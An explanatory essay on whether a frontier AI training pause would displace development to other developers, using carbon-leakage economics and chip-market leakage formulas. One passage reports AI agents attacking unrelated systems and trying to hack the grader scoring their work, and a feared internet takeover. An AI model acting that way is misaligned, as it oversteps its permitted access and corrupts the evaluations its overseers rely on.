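# Would a pause on frontier AI training displace development elsewhere?

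## What a training pause is and why people expect it to move development elsewhere

A training pause is a halt to AI training runs, or to the research that makes AI models more capable, above some stated limit. Existing models stay in use. Since 2023, people who worry about the risks of advanced AI have proposed pauses for single companies, for countries and for the whole world. A recurring objection is that if one developer stops, a less careful one will do the work instead. Decker (2026) gives a typical version in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker argues that only a company with a lead can spare the time and money for safety measures, so if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

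The strength of this objection depends on how much of the stopped work would reappear elsewhere, which people who raise it rarely state. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offered illustrative odds. Suppose a careful company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds powerful AI quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But this comparison assumes the rival would build it anyway, and about as soon. If the rival would pick up only a third of the abandoned work, or would finish years later, stopping could look like a better bet.

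### What frontier training involves and what a pause could stop

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. To build one, researchers first run many small experiments to learn which changes in design, data and procedure are worth trying at full size. Engineers meanwhile collect and filter the training data, which includes text, code, images and, increasingly, material that earlier models wrote. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in the data, and software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. This stage can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, the company trains the model further on tasks it can grade and on people's judgements of the model's replies.

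Training and running AI models takes compute, a word for the chips, data centres and electricity involved, and also for the number of calculations they perform. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that frontier work depends on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it some leverage. Much of the same hardware also does inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A company that stops training can therefore use its chips to sell more inference or to do safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, considers these two uses.

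Pauses vary in scope, and the narrowest delays a single training run. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

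Other research at the company continued during the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low. The model has many uncertain inputs, but the forecast effect is small because experiments and post-training continue, as does the use of existing models to speed up research. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the announcement stopped very little. Dearnaley replied that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

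A stricter pause would stop every training run above a set limit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed this in 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested basing the limit on training compute, the total computation used in a run, as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is. Smaller runs and ordinary research could continue.

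The most extensive pause would stop all capability research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving leaves it to the company whether to stop only its frontier training runs or its small-scale capability experiments too. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government wanting to stop all capability research could require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Even then, companies could stockpile data for later training, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

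### Pausing, pacing, and who takes part

Pacing means running capability research below its maximum speed without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve and complains that nobody yet knows how it would work. Under one design, from the AI Futures Project, each company would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it must publish, leaving 5% for capability work. Under another, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with their AI research, so the newest model could not speed up work on its successor. The term is used loosely, though, and the AI Futures Project lists a temporary full pause as its first option for "pacing". Both pacing and a full pause raise concerns about displacement, because a company that only slows down still gives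 its rivals a chance to gain ground.

Proposals also differ in who takes part. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops regardless of what others do. A conditional pause ends if named rivals do not join within a stated time. In an agreed pause, several developers or governments commit to stopping together. Irving defends a conditional version in which the company moves its capability staff to alignment and products during the pause, and resumes training if nobody follows. Whether a company should stop alone became a running dispute in late 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

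### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

The first widely known proposal was for an agreed pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. On whether other countries would catch up, the institute's FAQs said that very few developers could do such training runs at all, that none of them would win by building something uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for others to close the gap. The last point supports a short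 pause but weakens as the pause gets longer.

No leading laboratory stopped. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to halt the companies, and that executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom". More than 30,000 people had signed by then, but the letter's actual terms had less support than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander's account of a debate that year, reports that the debate's organisers could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause. Many participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large run anyway, so the pause would stop nothing. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, which might mean a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. The companies most likely to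 comply were also those that cared most about safety.

The idea came back in a different form in the summer of 2026, when over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

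Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

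His plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
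3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to outside evaluators, who can check later promises but do not slow development by themselves. The plan addresses displacement by delaying limits on speed until others agree. Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would provide more time without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

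He also said that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. With current models to study, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

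Other company leaders quickly voiced agreement. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. The week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the man calling for a slowdown ran the leading company, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

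In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which restates the three steps and proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe safe development was possible. Only the argument about authoritarian states concerns displacement, since the other two would hold even if no rival did any extra work. Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from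 the same rivalry, and wants a pause as soon as possible followed by negotiations with China.

### Carbon leakage and the five routes

Climate policy has the same problem. If one country taxes carbon dioxide and its neighbour does not, a steel plant in the taxing country may close because it can no longer compete, and a plant abroad may open and take over its customers. Emissions then fall in the taxing country but rise abroad, so total emissions fall by less than the taxing country's own. If the new plant burns more coal per tonne of steel, total emissions may even rise. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it with a leakage rate, the rise in an activity outside a rule's reach divided by the fall the rule causes within it. One remedy is a border adjustment, a charge or condition on imports that puts them under the same burden as domestic products.

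For AI, the activity is frontier training. A rule's coverage is the share of the world's frontier training effort that it binds. Developers bound by the rule are covered, and the rest are uncovered. The leakage rate can also be negative, when uncovered developers cut back too. That could happen because of diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leading developer to followers. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the leader stops improving its models, followers have less to copy, which is why the AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies.

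Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted several ways in which the work would move, among them hidden laboratories, departing researchers and loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Together with competition between companies and countries, these give five routes:

- **Competing companies:** uncovered companies in the same market expand their own training to win the customers, investors and staff of the one that paused.
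- **Foreign rivals:** developers in a country outside the pause press ahead, perhaps with their government's encouragement, while the leading country stands still.
- **Relocation:** covered companies, their researchers or their data centres move to a place where the rule does not apply.
- **Other training methods:** covered developers put their effort into techniques that raise capability while staying under the rule's limit, such as more efficient small models or further training of existing ones.
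- **Secret developers:** some groups carry on training illegally and out of sight, for instance by renting computers in another country over the internet.

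## How climate economists estimate displaced emissions

Economists estimate carbon leakage before a policy starts by simulating an economy with and without it, and afterwards by comparing the companies, industries or countries under the policy with similar ones outside it. Simulated leakage rates are typically between 5% and 25%, while several of the best-known comparisons find no leakage. Some of the reasons for this gap would not apply to a rule that stopped an activity altogether, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem that a training pause would not displace development.

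### How a carbon price changes emissions elsewhere

A steel plant that closes because a carbon tax has made it uncompetitive is an example of the competitiveness channel. At first, existing foreign plants produce more. Later, the taxed companies build their next plant abroad, or let an old one wear out without replacing it. Economists call this later stage investment leakage. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a small initial relocation can grow, because each arriving plant makes a place more attractive to the next one through suppliers, workers and infrastructure.

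Covered countries also burn less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world fuel prices and leads buyers in uncovered countries to burn more. This can happen even if no plant moves and no company loses a customer. The size of the effect depends on how strongly fuel producers and buyers in uncovered countries respond to price. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, adds a timing problem called the green paradox, in which producers who expect strict climate policy later may sell more fuel now.

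The spread of clean technology reduces leakage. A carbon price gives companies a reason to develop cleaner production methods. Companies in countries without a carbon price may then adopt these methods, especially where patents give little protection, and their emissions fall too. If this reduction outweighs the increases from other channels, leakage is negative.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, adds two more channels. Climate policy changes people's incomes and therefore how much they buy, which can raise or lower emissions elsewhere. Emissions can also move within the country that has the policy, which is called internal leakage. If a scheme exempts small plants, for example, production may shift to small plants that pollute more.

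### How leakage can turn negative

Leakage can be negative even without new technology. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows this with a model of two industries. Both use carbon and a clean input, a mix of capital and labour that is fixed in total but can move between the industries. The government raises the carbon tax on one industry, say electricity, but not the other.

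Electricity becomes dearer, so consumers buy more of the other product, and the untaxed industry grows and emits more. Meanwhile the power companies replace carbon with the clean input, for instance by building wind turbines. The capital and labour for the turbines come out of the untaxed industry, which therefore shrinks and emits less. Fullerton and colleagues call this the abatement resource effect. For a small tax rise, the net result is:

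change in untaxed emissions = *a* × *c* × (*b* − *p*) × change in the tax

The changes are percentages. The term *a* is the share of the clean input that the taxed industry uses, and *c* is carbon's share of that industry's costs. The elasticities of substitution, *b* and *p*, measure how readily people switch when relative prices change, with *b* for buyers choosing between the two products and *p* for taxed producers choosing between carbon and the clean input. Leakage is negative whenever *p* is larger than *b*.

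If *a* and *c* are both one half and the tax rises by 10%, untaxed emissions rise by nearly 4% when buyers switch easily (*b* = 1.5) and producers cannot switch at all (*p* = 0). They fall by nearly 4% when buyers are reluctant to switch (*b* = 0.5) and producers are flexible (*p* = 2). These are changes in the untaxed industry's own emissions, not leakage rates.

The result holds only if buyers don't regard the two products as identical, the taxed industry has some way to use less carbon, and the clean input can move. The model also leaves out the fall in world fuel prices, which is a serious omission. Carbone (2013), in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, put the same mechanism into a detailed simulation of the world economy, with a carbon tax that cut the electricity industry's emissions by 20%. At the values economists usually assume, leakage was positive, at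 about 9%. Carbone then tried about 50 combinations of elasticities. Leakage was negative in only four, and in all four Carbone had assumed that fuel prices would not drop. So the abatement resource effect is real in theory and reduces leakage, but it rarely makes leakage negative.

### How simulations made before a policy work

Most simulations use a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that describes all the markets in an economy at once. The modeller starts with accounts for a single year, which record what each industry bought from the others, what each country traded and how much fuel each industry burned. Carbone took these accounts from the Global Trade Analysis Project database, a common source that covers 57 industries in up to 112 regions, and combined the industries into 14 groups.

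The modeller then assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, competition keeps their profits at the normal level, and households spend their income in the way that suits them best. Capital and labour are usually fixed in total. They can move between industries but, in most leakage studies, not between countries. The modeller also chooses the elasticities and sets the remaining numbers so that the equations reproduce the starting year.

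The modeller then adds the policy, either a carbon tax or a limit on emissions, and the computer solves for a new set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Those prices determine output, trade, fuel use and emissions in each region, and therefore the leakage rate. If the policy is a limit, the computer also solves for the carbon price.

The estimate depends largely on the elasticities, which modellers cannot calculate from the starting year's accounts. Those accounts record what people bought at one set of prices, so they don't show how purchases would change if prices did. Modellers therefore take the elasticities from separate statistical studies or from convention.

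Trade elasticities, also called Armington elasticities, measure how readily buyers replace a domestic product with the foreign version. A small rise in the price of German steel moves a lot of production to China if buyers treat Chinese and German steel as nearly the same, but only a little if they care about quality, delivery times or long-standing suppliers.

Fuel-supply elasticities measure how far producers cut output when the price drops. If producers keep pumping whatever the price, the price drops until new buyers take the fuel that covered countries no longer want. If producers cut back readily, that fuel stays in the ground. Changing this one uncertain assumption in Carbone's simulation moved the leakage rate from 17% with the least responsive fuel supply to 9% at the usual values and 2% with the most responsive.

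### What the simulations show

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012. The estimates typically ran from 5% to 25% (mean 14%) without a border adjustment, and from −5% to 15% (mean 6%) with one. No estimate came near 100%, the rate at which increased emissions elsewhere would cancel out a policy's cuts.

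The two means come from somewhat different mixes of models and scenarios. Holding the other assumptions constant, Branger and Quirion estimated that a border adjustment lowers the leakage rate by 6 percentage points. In most general equilibrium models some leakage remains, because a charge on imports does not stop other countries from burning more fuel when it gets cheaper. For example, the charge does not apply to a foreign power station that burns more coal to supply local homes.

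Using high instead of low trade elasticities added about 3 points to the leakage rate. Even after accounting for all such differences, Branger and Quirion could explain only about half of the variation between estimates. The rest came from unidentified differences between models.

Chen and colleagues gathered a later set of 25 simulation studies, all of emissions trading, and found a wider range of leakage rates, from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, nearly twice the earlier mean. They think this is partly because their set includes models of single energy markets and of especially carbon-heavy industries, which tend to show more leakage than models of whole economies. Branger and Quirion had found higher rates in whole-economy models, so it remains unclear how the choice of model affects the estimates.

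Both reviews find that leakage falls as more of the world takes part, but their estimates of how fast it falls differ. According to Branger and Quirion, widening a policy from Europe alone (15% of world emissions) to most industrialised countries and China (71%) would lower the leakage rate by about 7 points. Chen and colleagues estimate a drop of 4.7 points for every additional tenth of world emissions covered, or about 26 points over the same expansion. Which countries join may matter as much as how many. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 simulation by Paroussos and others in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort, because China has a large market and uses a lot of energy in production.

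### What happened after real policies

Economists studying a policy after it takes effect have to estimate what would have happened without it, because emissions and trade also respond to recessions, fuel prices and growth in other countries. They therefore measure how outcomes changed for those under the policy and subtract the change for a comparison group.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but none for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) calculated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods traded among 40 countries, in 12 industries, from 1995 to 2007. They compared pairs of countries. If Kyoto caused leakage, the emissions from making goods that uncommitted countries sold to committed ones should have risen after ratification, relative to those from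 trade between countries with the same status. The paper also controls for anything that changed in a single country in a given year, since the countries that ratified may have differed from the others politically or economically.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that a country's commitment raised the carbon in its imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%, and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3%. At least five of the 12 industries showed leakage, including metals and paper. The 8% leaves out how much the committed countries cut at home, so it is not a leakage rate. The increase is also uncertain, because when they looked at importers and exporters separately, with fewer controls, committed countries did not import significantly more carbon. Those countries exported about 10% less, and their exports became cleaner. This is leakage only if their former customers bought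 the goods elsewhere instead.

Most of the other evidence comes from the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. Power stations and factories under the scheme must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. The authorities limit the number of permits, and companies can trade them.

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (2017), Naegele and Zaklan tested whether the scheme changed trade in European manufactured goods, measured both by value and by carbon content. They compared products with high carbon costs to products with low ones. Those costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, according to an early summary of their work, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* They used four measures of how strict the policy was and found no evidence of leakage. But in *Trade flows, carbon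 leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (2024), Wang and Kuusi used newer trade data and found that the scheme had raised the carbon content of European imports, though only moderately.

Multinationals are the companies one would most expect to move production, because they already have plants abroad. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) followed 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014, using the regional emissions that the companies had reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit organisation. The European scheme regulated 261 of them, and the rest served as the comparison group. If the scheme had caused leakage, the European share of the regulated companies' emissions would have fallen relative to the comparison group's. It did not, even in the industries that the European Commission considered most at risk.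 The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. That is the mean of Branger and Quirion's simulations, so the result conflicts less with a typical simulation than "no evidence of leakage" suggests. The study also covers only shifts within a company, so its data would not show a regulated steelmaker losing customers to an unrelated Indian one.

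Electricity gives the clearest case of displaced production. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) limits emissions from power plants in a group of northeastern US states. Their transmission lines reach states with no limit, and customers cannot tell where a kilowatt-hour came from. In *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018), Fell and Maniloff examined how generation shifted between power plants inside and outside the RGGI states. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper's main result was that the RGGI states imported more electricity, mainly from nearby gas plants, instead of cleaning up their own coal plants. Emissions outside rose, but total emissions could still fall because gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal. Gas was also getting cheaper at the time, and Zhou and Huang (2021), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, attributed more of the switch to cheap gas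 than to RGGI.

Simulations of electricity markets match these observations fairly well, with estimated leakage of about 45% for California's scheme and above 50% for RGGI. Leakage was high where the product from outside the scheme was a perfect substitute and the means of delivering it already existed.

Chen and colleagues also pooled the observational studies they judged reliable. They found no statistically significant effect on international trade or on emissions moved within companies. They did find a clear effect on investment, with companies under emissions trading putting more money into places without it. In China's regional pilot schemes, this happened within three years of the start, even though permits cost about $5 a tonne on average. Studies that look only at trade or current emissions could therefore miss leakage that begins with companies' decisions about where to build.

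### Why simulations show more leakage, and what a full halt would change

The gap exists partly because the two methods measure different effects. A drop in world fuel prices affects regulated and unregulated companies alike, so comparing the two groups misses its effect. Most general equilibrium models include this effect, often as the largest source of leakage. Conversely, many simulations leave out investment leakage because they do not let capital cross borders.

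The policies were also mild. Permits in the European scheme averaged about €10 a tonne in the years that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, and vulnerable industries received many of theirs free. A steelmaker with free permits still gains by cutting emissions and selling the permits it does not use, but its total costs barely rise, so it has little reason to leave. *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a guide from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, suggests that low prices and free permits may explain why early studies found so little leakage. It cites later work on historical data by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put average leakage at 25% and 13% respectively, well within the range of the simulations. But the Chinese pilots moved investment even though their prices were lower than Europe's, so a low price does not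 guarantee low leakage.

Displacement also takes time. A company that has already paid for a blast furnace will keep using it as long as sales cover the running costs, even if it would never build another one there. A study of a scheme's early years will therefore detect little movement. Many simulations skip this stage and compare the economy before the policy with the economy after everyone has adjusted. One study of German companies, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite, supports this explanation. It found that the European scheme encouraged investment abroad, but mainly among companies with little capital tied up in plant.

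A full halt to frontier training would not give developers the protection that low carbon prices and free permits give industrial firms. A steelmaker charged €10 a tonne for its emissions can pay and keep producing, but a developer under a ban could not buy permission to train at any price, and a free permit would exempt it from the ban. The developer also could not keep its customers by charging slightly more for a better model, because it would have no better model to sell.

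Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' theoretical model gives another reason for caution. At low carbon prices, companies do not adopt new technology and leakage is slight. At higher prices, they invest in cleaner methods, which spread to their foreign plants, and leakage can become negative. At very high prices, so little production remains in the covered region that developing cleaner methods for it is no longer profitable, and leakage turns positive again. A ban is equivalent to a carbon price above this range.

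Simulations don't help much in estimating leakage from a 100% cut in emissions. Branger and Quirion describe two sets of simulations in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10%, 20% and then 30%. As the cuts deepen, the leakage rate rises from 15% to 21% in one set and falls from 32% to 27% in the other. Neither trend can be reliably extrapolated to a 100% cut.

The abatement resource effect could also reverse. A taxed power company draws in capital and workers to keep producing electricity with less carbon. A paused developer has no permitted way to keep training, so it would release researchers and compute for others to hire or rent, unless it used them for safety research or existing products.

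Short time periods and sunk investment in plant limit how much emissions are displaced, and they would partly limit the displacement of AI training too. Developers outside the pause would need chips, data centres and staff before they could take over the abandoned work, so a pause of a few weeks would end before they could add much. Over several years, they could build what they lacked. The investment required would still slow that expansion, but existing plant would no longer keep the original work in place, because a training ban would force data centres to switch to other work, whereas a blast furnace can keep making steel under a carbon price.

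## A leakage rate for AI training and how it depends on who is covered

Applied to a training pause, the leakage rate that economists use for carbon becomes:

*L* = rise in frontier training outside the pause ÷ fall in frontier training inside it

Both changes are measured against what developers would have done without the pause, which matters because AI is growing so quickly. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. If an uncovered developer would have doubled its training anyway, it could do so during a pause without adding to leakage.

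*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable computing allowances for AI companies and uses "AI leakage" to mean only companies relocating to avoid needing allowances. The leakage rate here includes every route by which training could move.

### Leakage and incomplete coverage

Suppose the world does 100 units of frontier training a year, 60 by covered developers and 40 by everyone else. If the covered developers stop and the others carry on as before, the pause leaves 40% of the world's training in place but displaces none, so leakage is zero. If the others instead expand from 40 units to 55, leakage is 15/60, or 25%.

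A complete pause by the covered developers reduces world training by:

coverage × (1 − *L*)

In the second case that is 60% × 75%, or 45%.

People often confuse incomplete coverage with leakage. "China will carry on regardless" is a claim about coverage, whereas "China will take over the work" is about leakage. Decker's warning that trailing companies would catch up with the leaders doesn't depend on leakage, since they would catch up simply by continuing. Fixing incomplete coverage requires more participants, but the existing participants can reduce leakage, for example by keeping their idle chips out of rivals' hands.

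### Compute, dates and danger

Training compute is the easiest unit to count, but it treats an hour on a given chip as equally important whoever uses it, and extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research roughly 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root relationship, in which 10% more compute makes research about 5% faster.

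Supporters of a pause mostly want to delay dangerous capabilities, so it may be more useful to look at the date on which anyone first reaches a given capability:

time leakage = 1 − (delay achieved ÷ length of the pause)

Suppose the leading company would reach some capability in month 6 and its nearest rival in month 10. If the leader pauses for a year, it gets there in month 18, but the rival still gets there in month 10. The 12-month pause delays the capability by only 4 months, so time leakage is 67%, although no training has moved.

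If the rival also gains 10% more compute, on Parrack's figures it would arrive about two weeks earlier, and time leakage would rise to 71%. Incomplete coverage accounts for 67 of those points and displacement for only 4. Extending the pause to two years would not help on this measure, because the rival would still arrive in month 10. But if the rival depends on copying the leader's models, it might not arrive until month 14, and time leakage from the one-year pause would be 33%.

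Neither unit takes account of how careful the developers are. To include that, let *F* be the fall in covered training, and suppose each unit of outside training is *ρ* times as dangerous as a covered unit. The pause removes *F* units of danger and the outsiders add *ρLF*, so the net reduction is:

*F* − *ρLF* = *F*(1 − *ρL*)

The pause backfires only if *ρL* is greater than 1. If a quarter of the work moves, outsiders would have to be more than four times as dangerous per unit of work for that to happen. In Dearnaley's illustrative example, a careful company has a 20% chance of things going wrong and its rival has a 40% chance. If the ratio of those chances is used as the ratio of danger, *ρ* is 2, and stopping would backfire if more than half of the work moved.

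The condition accounts only for training that moves to developers outside the pause. A pause might also make those developers' existing work more dangerous, for example by putting a careless company in the lead, and this could happen even with no leakage. Safety research that covered developers do during the pause would count in the pause's favour.

### How idle chips could reach other developers

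A developer that stops training has spare chips. If it gives them up, chips become cheaper to buy or rent and other developers use more of them, as happens with fuel when only some countries tax carbon. Supply and demand determine the size of the effect.

Let *Q* be the world's total use of AI chips and *F* the amount that covered developers stop using for training. They release a share *k* of this and turn the rest over to inference or other permitted work. That leaves *kF* chips without a user, and the price drops by some percentage *x* until the surplus is gone. It goes in two ways:

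- **Suppliers provide less.** If *ε* is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which suppliers cut back when the price drops by 1%), supply falls by *εxQ*.
- **Uncovered buyers use more.** They make up a share *θ* of chip demand. If *η* is the size of their price elasticity (the percentage by which they increase their use when the price drops by 1%), their use rises by *ηθxQ*.

Together these must equal the amount released:

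*kF* = *εxQ* + *ηθxQ*

Outsiders therefore take up a fraction *ηθ* / (*ε* + *ηθ*) of the released chips. They put a share *f* of those into frontier training and use the rest for other things. Dividing their extra frontier training by *F* gives the leakage rate:

*L* = *k f ηθ* / (*ε* + *ηθ*)

The formula works best for modest price changes. It assumes that *k* already includes any extra chip use by the covered developers. It leaves out every other channel, including the loss of customers to rivals and the slower flow of ideas from a paused leader.

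Böhringer and Rosendahl's *Understanding Carbon Leakage* shows that the climate version of this channel and the competitiveness channel reinforce each other. If that also holds for AI, adding separate estimates of the two would understate the total.

The next table shows the results for three uncovered shares, with *η*, *k* and *f* all set to 1. These values, like the two supply elasticities, are illustrative.

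| Uncovered share of chip demand (*θ*) | Leakage if supply is flexible (*ε* = 1) | Leakage if supply is inflexible (*ε* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 33% |

Reducing the uncovered share from 0.75 to 0.10 removes about four-fifths of the leakage when chip supply is flexible, but less than three-fifths when it is inflexible. With inflexible supply, manufacturers keep producing the chips, and someone still uses them.

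Setting *k* and *f* to 1 means that covered developers release all their idle chips and outsiders use all the extra chips for frontier training. If covered developers instead release 30% of their idle training compute and outsiders put half of that into frontier training, the 56% in the table falls to 56% × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 8%. Outsiders would then have to be 12 times as dangerous per unit for the pause to backfire, compared with 1.8 times at 56%.

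### What the chip market suggests about these values

Chip supply looks inflexible in the short run. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. But output can change a lot over several quarters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. That growth presumably reflects earlier orders, so it does not directly measure *ε*.

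Leakage depends on how far supply would shrink. The owners of a chip factory have already paid for it and would want to keep it busy, though they could switch some production to phone and laptop chips. During a pause of a few weeks, hardly any supply could disappear, because the data centres already exist. With *ε* at zero, the formula reduces to *L* = *kf*. Wider coverage would then do nothing to stop the remaining outsiders from taking up released chips, although it might still lower *k* or *f*.

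*Carbon Leakage* (Habermacher, 2015) suggests that leakage from fossil fuels could eventually approach 100%, because oil that one country saves today is still there for another to burn later. Unused computing time, by contrast, can't be saved for later, and chips lose value as better ones arrive.

The value of *k* may be low, because paused companies would have plenty of other uses for their chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. A company that stopped training could use its chips to serve customers whose usage it now has to limit. Parrack likewise assumes that companies would keep deploying their models. Governments could also require this, as in the AI Futures Project's design.

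Still, large blocks of chips do sometimes pass from one frontier developer to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as Epoch AI describes. It holds the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI had not paused, but a company that had paused could make a similar deal, and then *k* and *f* might both be high.

Even a company that keeps all its chips could free some of its rivals' chips for training. If it sells more inference, it may take customers from them and leave them with spare chips. The formula doesn't count this, although the rivals would also lose revenue that they could have spent on research.

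### Coverage from one company to the whole world

The share of chips outside a pause depends on who uses them, who owns them and where they are, and the data differ for each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five largest American frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Its middle estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies use chips for many other things. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide.

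Anthropic therefore used about 7% of the total. If it paused alone, *θ* would be about 0.93, and outsiders would take up 48% of any chips it released if supply is flexible and 82% if it is inflexible. The other four developers used about a third of the compute outside Anthropic. If they got a third of the chips outsiders took up and put half of those into research and training, roughly as OpenAI did with its compute in 2025, *f* would be about 17%. Leakage would then be between 8% and 14%, even if Anthropic released all its chips. Frontier developers probably want chips more than most buyers do, which would make the rate higher.

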